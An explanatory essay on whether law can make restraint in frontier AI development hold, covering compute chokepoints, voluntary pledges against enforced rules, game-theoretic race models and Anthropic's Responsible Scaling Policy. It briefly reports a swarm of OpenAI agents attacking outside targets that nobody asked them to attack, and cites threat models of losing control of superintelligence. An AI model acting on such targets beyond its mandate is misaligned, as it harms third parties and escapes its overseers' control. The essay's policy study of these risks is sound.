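# Can Regulation Make Restraint in AI Development Hold?

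## What would it mean for regulation to limit dangerous AI?

Frontier AI regulation consists of existing and proposed laws on how companies build, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The few companies that make such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier developers. Most of the proposed laws respond to worries about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause or enable mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or the building of more dangerous AI without human supervision. Some developers say that work toward such capabilities should slow down, and some have promised to slow it themselves. Whether a law could make that restraint hold depends on how the technology works and on what people mean by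 "limit", since they use the word for several quite different aims.

### How a developer makes a model, and what it takes to run one

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text using hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. In training, a computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further training rewards the model for outputs such as useful answers and working programs. Developers do not write the model's abilities in by hand, and they cannot say exactly what it will be able to do before they train it.

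Training produces a file of weights. Running the model from that file is called inference, and it happens every time a chatbot replies. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

Training a model takes far more computing work, or compute, than running one copy of it. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP for each weight and each token of text (a word or part of one), while producing a token takes about two per weight. So training a model on 10 trillion tokens uses as much compute as having it write 30 trillion. That would take a single chip thousands of years, so developers run a great many chips side by side for months. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper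 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. A company with millions of customers also needs a vast number of chips for inference because it runs a vast number of copies, but somebody who wants one copy for a bad purpose needs only a few chips.

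This gap matters for law because a government can regulate large training runs but has no comparable way to regulate a few chips in an office. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, which fill a building, draw a lot of electricity, and come from only a few factories. That makes training hardware a chokepoint, an essential input that few actors control. A government can set a compute threshold and attach a duty or a ban to any training run that exceeds it. Barnett cautions that the sharp line between training and inference depends on how AI is currently built. "Reasoning" models already gain ability by running for longer, which moves some of the work from training to inference.

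### The claim under examination

The case for regulation as a brake on dangerous AI has three parts:

1. Some AI development is dangerous enough that someone should restrain it.
2. Developers will not reliably restrain themselves.
3. Law can make them do so.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, and much of the public argument comes from people talking about different ones.

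Barnett defines dangerous AI broadly, to include models that could cause catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such models, and models that someone could modify to do either. On this definition, a system that merely speeds up AI research may need restraint even if it could not hurt anybody itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has moved towards a similar worry. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By September he had two further reasons for concern, which he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the making of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did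 little damage, and Amodei's fear rests on a forecast of a more capable swarm with the same faults in 6 to 12 months. A law against dangerous development has to act on forecasts of this kind, because waiting for proof may mean waiting until the dangerous model exists.

The philosopher Tim Juvshik (2023) describes a free-rider problem with self-restraint. Everyone gains if the industry proceeds carefully, but each company gains more by pushing ahead while the others are careful. Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, since companies copy a rival whose good practices attract staff and customers, but he doubts that this is enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he holds that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,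 Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

The last part of the claim gets less attention than it should. If promises fail, that is a reason to want something stronger, but not evidence that it will work. Juvshik wants rules with real penalties, up to heavy fines and the closing of experiments, but he observes that countries can free-ride on each other just as companies can. Two other objections to this part of the claim lead to opposite policies. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, want stronger restraint. They argue that regulators cannot reliably tell which models will prove dangerous, so approving models case by case may only give official approval to risky work,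 according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. President Trump has rejected a slowdown altogether for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

### A promise, a supervised rule and a ban

"Self-regulation" can mean anything from a press release to a regime with inspectors. Comparing the same rule in several legal forms makes the differences easier to see.

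In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports the figure and notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is a voluntary commitment, a developer's public promise to limit its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. It is weak even for a voluntary commitment, because Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent undertakings.

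Suppose that Anthropic wrote the same 14 days into its safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Suppose also that a government agency had to approve the framework, could inspect the company's records, and could fine it for starting on day ten. That would be enforced self-regulation, in which the firm writes the rule and the state approves and enforces it.

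Amodei's outline for legislation goes somewhat further than this. Companies would assess their own risks, but they wouldn't have the final say. The law would set the initial waiting period, a qualified agency could lengthen it, and regulators could block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

A ban would leave no part of the limit for the firm to write. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei opposes that sort of measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first, because the benefits are large, and because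 he believes careful developers can build AI safely. With the third reason, he is denying that the danger warrants a ban, and that objection would hold even if a ban were easy to enforce.

### Four things "limit" can mean

In the most demanding sense, regulation would prevent anyone, anywhere, from building the capability for as long as the rule stands. Barnett describes how this might require states to prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. They would also need verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement, because a single successful hidden project would defeat the policy.

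Delaying a dangerous capability is a more modest goal than preventing it, and the value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, spent on making models behave as their makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A compute threshold meant to prevent a capability also tends to only delay it, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the bottom of that range, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. To keep preventing the capability, the government would have to lower the threshold or restrict research into better methods.

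A third aim, nonproliferation, is to keep the capability in few hands, which accepts that somebody will have it. Export controls on chips work this way. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei has backed bills that would track Nvidia's AI chips abroad more closely, further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months. None of these bills would stop an American company from training any model. Nonproliferation also doesn't ensure that those who have the capability will handle it safely.

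The law may instead leave the capability alone and change how it is developed, by requiring tests before release, protection of the weights against theft, outside evaluators inside the company, and accident reports. An older model for this is the 1975 Asilomar conference, after which research on new DNA techniques continued. Homeland Security Newswire credits the conference with keeping that research from outpacing the understanding of the techniques' risks, but is less hopeful about AI, on the ground that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may.

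A rule can fail at one of these aims and succeed at another. A law might require every American developer to show, before release, that its model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. If every company complies, but two years later a foreign laboratory publishes a model that gives such help freely, the law has failed at prevention. It may still have delayed the spread of this capability by two years, if an American company would otherwise have released such a model at once. It kept the capability in few hands only until the foreign release. It also made the American models safer, and they stay safer afterward. Someone who says that regulation "works" and someone who says that it "can't work" could both be describing this law accurately, so anyone judging a rule has to specify which aim they mean.

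The most common objection to limiting dangerous AI is that it has already spread too far to control. AI models are files, and the weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, come to around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Capabilities can also spread through theft, independent discovery, or distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. No procedure exists to reverse this spread, known as diffusion. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, since even an honest developer could not prove to a rival state that no copy remained. Objectors conclude that governments should give up on control and work instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand harmful use of what has already spread. This is a strong argument against prevention and nonproliferation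 for capabilities that have already spread, but a much weaker one against making the next model more carefully or delaying a capability that nobody has yet built. Barnett concludes from the same fact that states must act before the training run, because afterwards they would have to police every small cluster able to run the resulting model.

### From relinquishment to pacing

The argument is older than the current technology. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (Joy, 2000). He argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large-scale activities. The new technologies would need only knowledge, which put them within reach of small groups,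 and their products could copy themselves. He thought defensive shields would be unachievable in time, or as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant that people would stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He wrote that such ideas could not be taken back once they were out.

Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, made because they were hard to create but easy to duplicate afterwards. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy thought it would be harder to verify that anyone had stopped work on these technologies, because they were thoroughly commercial and forbidden work would be difficult to tell from legitimate work. Under inspection, companies would lose some of their secrets and everyone would lose some privacy.

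AI only partly matches what he feared. Running a stolen model looks much like the danger he described, since it is cheap and within the reach of a few people, but training a frontier model takes the kind of large facility he expected the new technologies not to need. Critics at the time thought relinquishment was hopeless anyway. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published that May, dismissed his thoughts on it as unrealistic.

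The next widely noticed call was narrower. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the time on shared safety protocols, with independent audits. The delay was meant to make development safer, and the letter expressly did not call for a pause on AI in general. It has gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec research institute Mila.

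No pause followed. Juvshik noted within weeks that no mechanism existed to enforce one, and that OpenAI was continuing to roll out GPT-4 while saying that powerful systems needed regulation. Amodei later argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones, so the time would have been wasted. That is a fair point, but the letter also proposed using the time to build regulators, audits and a system for tracking large pools of compute, none of which required better models. In September 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

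The calls in 2026 to limit AI development were mostly for pacing. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei's two essays followed in the autumn. He uses "pacing" to mean that training continues but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders confirm it. Barnett argues that a government that wants high assurance would need largely the same machinery for pacing as for a halt, because in both cases it has to be able to see who is training what. Governments that accept less certainty could rely on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks, and do without most of that monitoring.

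## Why would a developer that sees the danger keep going?

A company can believe that a technology is dangerous and still have a sound commercial reason to build it, because its own restraint doesn't stop its rivals. Juvshik describes this as a free-rider problem, which is a type of collective action problem. He compares it to a subway that a whole city wants but nobody wants to pay for. A passenger who skips the fare saves money and can still ride, as long as most others pay. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out when this problem arises and what would fix it.

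### A game between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each choose whether to hold (stop and make the next model safe) or race. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a laboratory cares about, including profit, standing and its share of any disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds | B races |
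|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds, A gets 6 by holding and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding and 3 by racing. Racing gives A 2 more points whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither laboratory is reckless or ignorant, because the payoffs already account for the danger. Promises to hold don't solve the problem, because if A believes B's promise, A still gains 2 points by breaking its own. Anthropic gave a collective-action reason of this kind when it loosened its safety policy in 2026.

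Suppose a government imposes a fine F on a laboratory that races, and catches it with probability q, so the average penalty is qF. If the rival holds, racing yields 8 − qF, compared with 6 for holding. If the rival races, racing yields 3 − qF, compared with 1 for holding. In both cases, holding is better once qF exceeds 2. A fine of 10 therefore works if the chance of detection is above 20%. A fine of 4 needs a chance above 50%, and a fine of 2 fails even if inspectors catch every offender. The penalty must also be larger if the gain from racing is larger. If racing alone yielded 16 instead of 8, the average penalty would have to exceed 10, so a fine of 10 would fail at any rate of detection. This example does not show whether real AI laws set fines on this scale.

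When the threat of a fine works, both laboratories hold, neither pays, and each gets 6 instead of 3. A developer in this position has a selfish reason to ask for a law that binds both itself and its rivals.

Greater danger doesn't necessarily change the outcome. Suppose the race also carries a risk of catastrophe, which lowers each laboratory's payoff by another 10 points on average. If A expects B to race and create the same risk anyway, A subtracts 10 from both of its options, and racing is still ahead by 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a general version of this result for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most valuable work. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone alike and waiting would not make it less likely, the risk doesn't affect each company's choice between racing and waiting. Companies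 then race even when they expect to lose by it on average, in what the paper calls the "suicide region". To avoid this, it proposes that companies agree in advance to share enough of the winner's profits that winning matters less.

The result depends on the premise that one developer's restraint makes no difference to the danger. That may be true of a small company far behind the leader, but it is much less plausible for the leader, whose pause would delay the most dangerous model.

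### When assurance is enough

Mutual holding might be worth more to each laboratory if customers pay more for models they trust, or if the laboratories have come to fear a disaster more. If it were worth 9 to each instead of 6, with the rest of the table unchanged, A would do better by holding when B holds, with 9 against 8. A would still do better by racing when B races, with 3 against 1. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold and one in which both race.

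A's choice now depends on what it expects of B. If B will hold with probability p, A gets 9p + (1 − p) on average by holding and 8p + 3(1 − p) by racing, so holding is better when p is above two thirds. An inspector who can show each laboratory that the other has stopped would be enough, without any penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma the same inspector would achieve nothing without a penalty, because a laboratory gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold. A small fine that takes away 1 point on average lowers the threshold for p from two thirds to one third in the stag hunt, but has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

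The laboratories may also be in a game that theorists call Deadlock, where both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. If each valued mutual racing at 7 and mutual restraint at 6, they would have no dilemma to escape and no reason to want a rule, even if the public bore terrible risks. A law would then have to restrain developers against their wishes for other people's sake, so regulators could expect much less help from them.

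Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model fits the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of a stag hunt. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it risks both war between great powers and loss of control, so a state that puts its survival first should prefer mutual restraint.

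*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is ruinous for both. If the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that both race when they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. These boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the states are somewhat less sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Nobody can measure that uncertainty, and a modest change in it can shift the same two states from one of these situations to another. The paper is a preprint, and two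 of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, and if the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on the "enmity" between them, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

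Armstrong and colleagues then look for the point at which no team can gain by changing its safety level. When no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where μ is the maximum skill, e the enmity and n the number of teams. If μ is at least en, the chance is zero. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for a maximum skill of 2 and an enmity of 1.

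| | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. As teams are added, each becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also takes risks. Enmity also raises the risk, and halving it among five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

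There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. And when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's skill than if they know only their own.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can instead speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

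When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is stable but racing at all times is not. In between, either can happen. The boundaries of this middle range are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the middle range is a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. The firms there face a stag hunt, in which both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing.

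In the low-risk range both firms earn more by racing, so they face no dilemma. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. A risk that is low by that measure could still be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms had to bear some of society's losses. Liability law could therefore help even if no developer made a promise, by bringing a firm's losses closer to the public's.

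Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually makes the race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if firms can hide new AI models until release, then in much of the middle range pacing survives only when the delay before release is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build up a lead before its rival notices. The findings differ because of what a firm can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm that learns how close the race is can only adjust its own caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it can respond to a breach by racing, and the threat of that response deters both firms from cheating. Real developers can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide here, and it supports rules that make companies disclose what they have built internally.

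The same kind of threat can work in the two-laboratory game if it is played repeatedly. Suppose that both laboratories hold until one of them races, and then both race forever. With the original payoffs, a laboratory that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 3 in every later round. Holding is the better choice as long as each laboratory values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) says such arrangements require patient players, a game with no fixed end, and the ability of everyone to see what the others do. He argues that AI development fails to meet these conditions. His argument is most convincing if one company could win outright, because a laboratory that expects to win expects no later rounds in which it could be punished. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if safety is already far behind, the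 leader races forever even under the strategies that would otherwise sustain pacing. It would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so restraint is easier to establish early.

### Pledges with penalties attached

If racing is sometimes harmless, a law that punishes all of it will do some damage. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as a race in which developers choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is faster and cheaper. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, but a developer that took risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The simulation has 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever competitors are doing well rather than calculate their best move.

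If unsafe work is 50% faster, the formulas give three zones. When the chance of disaster is below about 33%, developers as a group earn more by taking the risk. When it is above about 78%, they settle on safe work without any pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if everyone worked safely, but most end up working unsafely. Only this middle zone needs a rule. A penalty for all unsafe work reduces unsafe work in this middle zone, but an effective one also suppresses worthwhile risk-taking in the low-risk zone. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which is hardest when a technology is new.

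Han and colleagues propose optional pledges instead. Two developers can agree to work safely, and if one signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can penalize it by slowing its progress. Developers that refuse to sign go unpunished, but refusing brings them little advantage in the middle zone, because those willing to sign race against any developer that refuses. In the simulations, the pledges reduced unsafe work in the middle zone without restricting low-risk innovation. They worked less well when punishing a cheat harmed the punisher too much, since some developers then signed and raced anyway. The penalty makes these pledges stronger than the voluntary commitments that AI companies have made.

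The finding about over-regulation should be applied with caution because the model counts only developers' gains and losses. In the model, a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable because the developer that takes the risk loses only its own earnings and nobody else is harmed. That assumption may be reasonable when an ordinary product fails, but not when an AI system helps someone start a pandemic. Optional pledges have a similar weakness, since a developer that declines to sign could cause a catastrophe by itself.

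### The chance that somebody goes ahead

Even without competition for profit, a large enough group of developers is likely to include one that goes ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone but estimate a project's value with some error. If the project is harmful, whoever overestimates its value most will carry it out. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

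If each of n actors has a probability p of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n actors goes ahead with probability p, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 23% for 5 actors and 92% for 50. A law can lower p or n. Cutting the number of capable actors from 50 to 10 lowers the chance to about 40%, as does keeping all 50 but making each only 1% likely to proceed. Either change helps a great deal but still leaves a large risk.

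These figures assume independence, which probably makes them too high for AI. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of people and read the same research, so their errors tend to coincide. If all 50 always made the same decision, the chance would stay at 5%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should be more reluctant to do so than their own judgement suggests. They recognise that the problem can also arise in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. Some people who acted against the consensus were right.

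### Objections to the models

All these results rest on invented payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say readers should trust the order of the payoffs in their tables and little else. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but setting a fine requires knowing how much a company gains by racing.

Experiments can show how players behave when the payoffs are fixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race between two companies. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the race lasts nine rounds on average, and a safe choice moves a company forward 1 step while an unsafe one moves it 1.5. Each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Two companies that always play safe earn 59 points each, while two that always play unsafe earn 68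 each if they escape disaster, so mutual safety earns more on average only when the risk of ruin is above about 13%. The experiment found that falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices. If real companies behave the same way, a developer's caution depends on its position as well as its values, and a careful leader may become less careful once a rival overtakes it. However, players risk only points, so the result is weak evidence of how executives would treat a danger to their own lives.

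Another objection is that safety may be profitable. If good practices attract customers and staff, as Amodei believes, they raise the payoff for restraint and could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Han and colleagues compare AI developers with vaccine makers, who profit only after showing the authorities that their product is safe. An AI developer can usually release its model and collect the money at once. Customers notice when a model makes mistakes in their accounts, but they can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. The market therefore rewards some kinds of safety much more than others, and a rule requiring approval before release would extend the reward to the kinds that customers can't see.

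Reputation and liability already restrain developers to some degree, and a model that leaves them out will exaggerate the need for new penalties. In the two-laboratory game, an expected lawsuit or loss of trust that takes away more than 2 points has the same effect as a fine. But both depend on someone tracing the harm to the company, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. They are weakest against the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed the value of any developer.

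Talk of a race can also help to create one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer cannot treat its rival's choice as fixed. Han, Santos and colleagues, in *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, describe governments that invest in AI for fear of missing out, which feeds talk of a race and makes everyone more anxious. Such talk would change nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race anyway, but it could be decisive in the stag hunt above. A laboratory that is 70% sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too. If alarming speeches lower its confidence to 60%, it does better by racing, and its rival then has good reason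 to race as well.

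## How well have AI companies kept their promises of restraint?

AI companies have been making public promises about dangerous models since 2023, long enough to compare the promises with what the companies have done since. The first large set came in July 2023, when the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

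### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities by attacking them as an enemy would (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, to help people recognise AI-generated content, to publish what their models can and can't do, and to support research on social risks and on problems such as climate change. None of the eight commitments set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop. The commitments at first covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

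Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

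Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, or about 8 of a possible 48 points, and 11 companies scored zero. Weight security matters for restraint because holding back a dangerous model achieves little if somebody steals the weights.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Some of the zeros probably belong to companies that guard them well, and others to companies that hardly make models. The method can also overstate a company's compliance, because its own statements count as evidence. The 53% is therefore the share of promises that an outsider could confirm from company documents, and companies may have kept more or fewer. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the design of the commitments,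 since nobody set up a way to monitor them. They also note that the public record doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, leading developers signed a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These went further than the first set because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Outsiders usually can't see whether a company's own staff thought a released model was too risky. To break the Seoul promise visibly, a company would have to publish a finding that its model was above the threshold and then release it anyway.

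### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a conditional promise of this kind in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP was the first safety framework from a frontier developer, and its history is the best-documented test of whether such a promise lasts.

The RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. If a newer model passed a set capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic intended to require these safeguards before launching new models, and even before training them, so it would have to delay a model if the safeguards weren't ready.

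Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) partly worked. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. To meet the standard, it had developed classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous content. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says that the RSP pushed it to build these defences, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

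Anthropic had already dropped another part of the promise by then. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know the next limit before reaching it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but left it out of its main list of revisions. The company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Obsolete, these lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also promised in 2023.

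On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the structure of its policy with version 3.0. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards, which had been conditions Anthropic set for itself, are now among those recommendations. The public also gets more information than before. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances, but these did not yet apply to the models of February 2026.

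Anthropic gives three reasons. The first is that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The second reason is that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had barely begun. The third is that one company might be unable to provide some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

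The RAND finding is a serious reason for the retreat, because a promise doesn't protect anyone if it can't be kept. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model needed ASL-3, it added the safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept the same rule for higher levels. But that rule might have forced it to stop, because the safeguards might not exist in time. A company in a prisoner's dilemma tries hardest to avoid stopping while its rivals continue. Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, so it was more open about the retreat than it had to be.

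There is a respectable case for changing such policies often. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should develop safety frameworks like software, releasing them early and correcting them repeatedly, because a fully researched standard could take decades. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the important open questions. Anthropic revises its framework often, but it has done badly on the most important open question, which was how to define its higher levels. In February 2026, nine months after it reached ASL-3, it described those levels as still "largely undefined".

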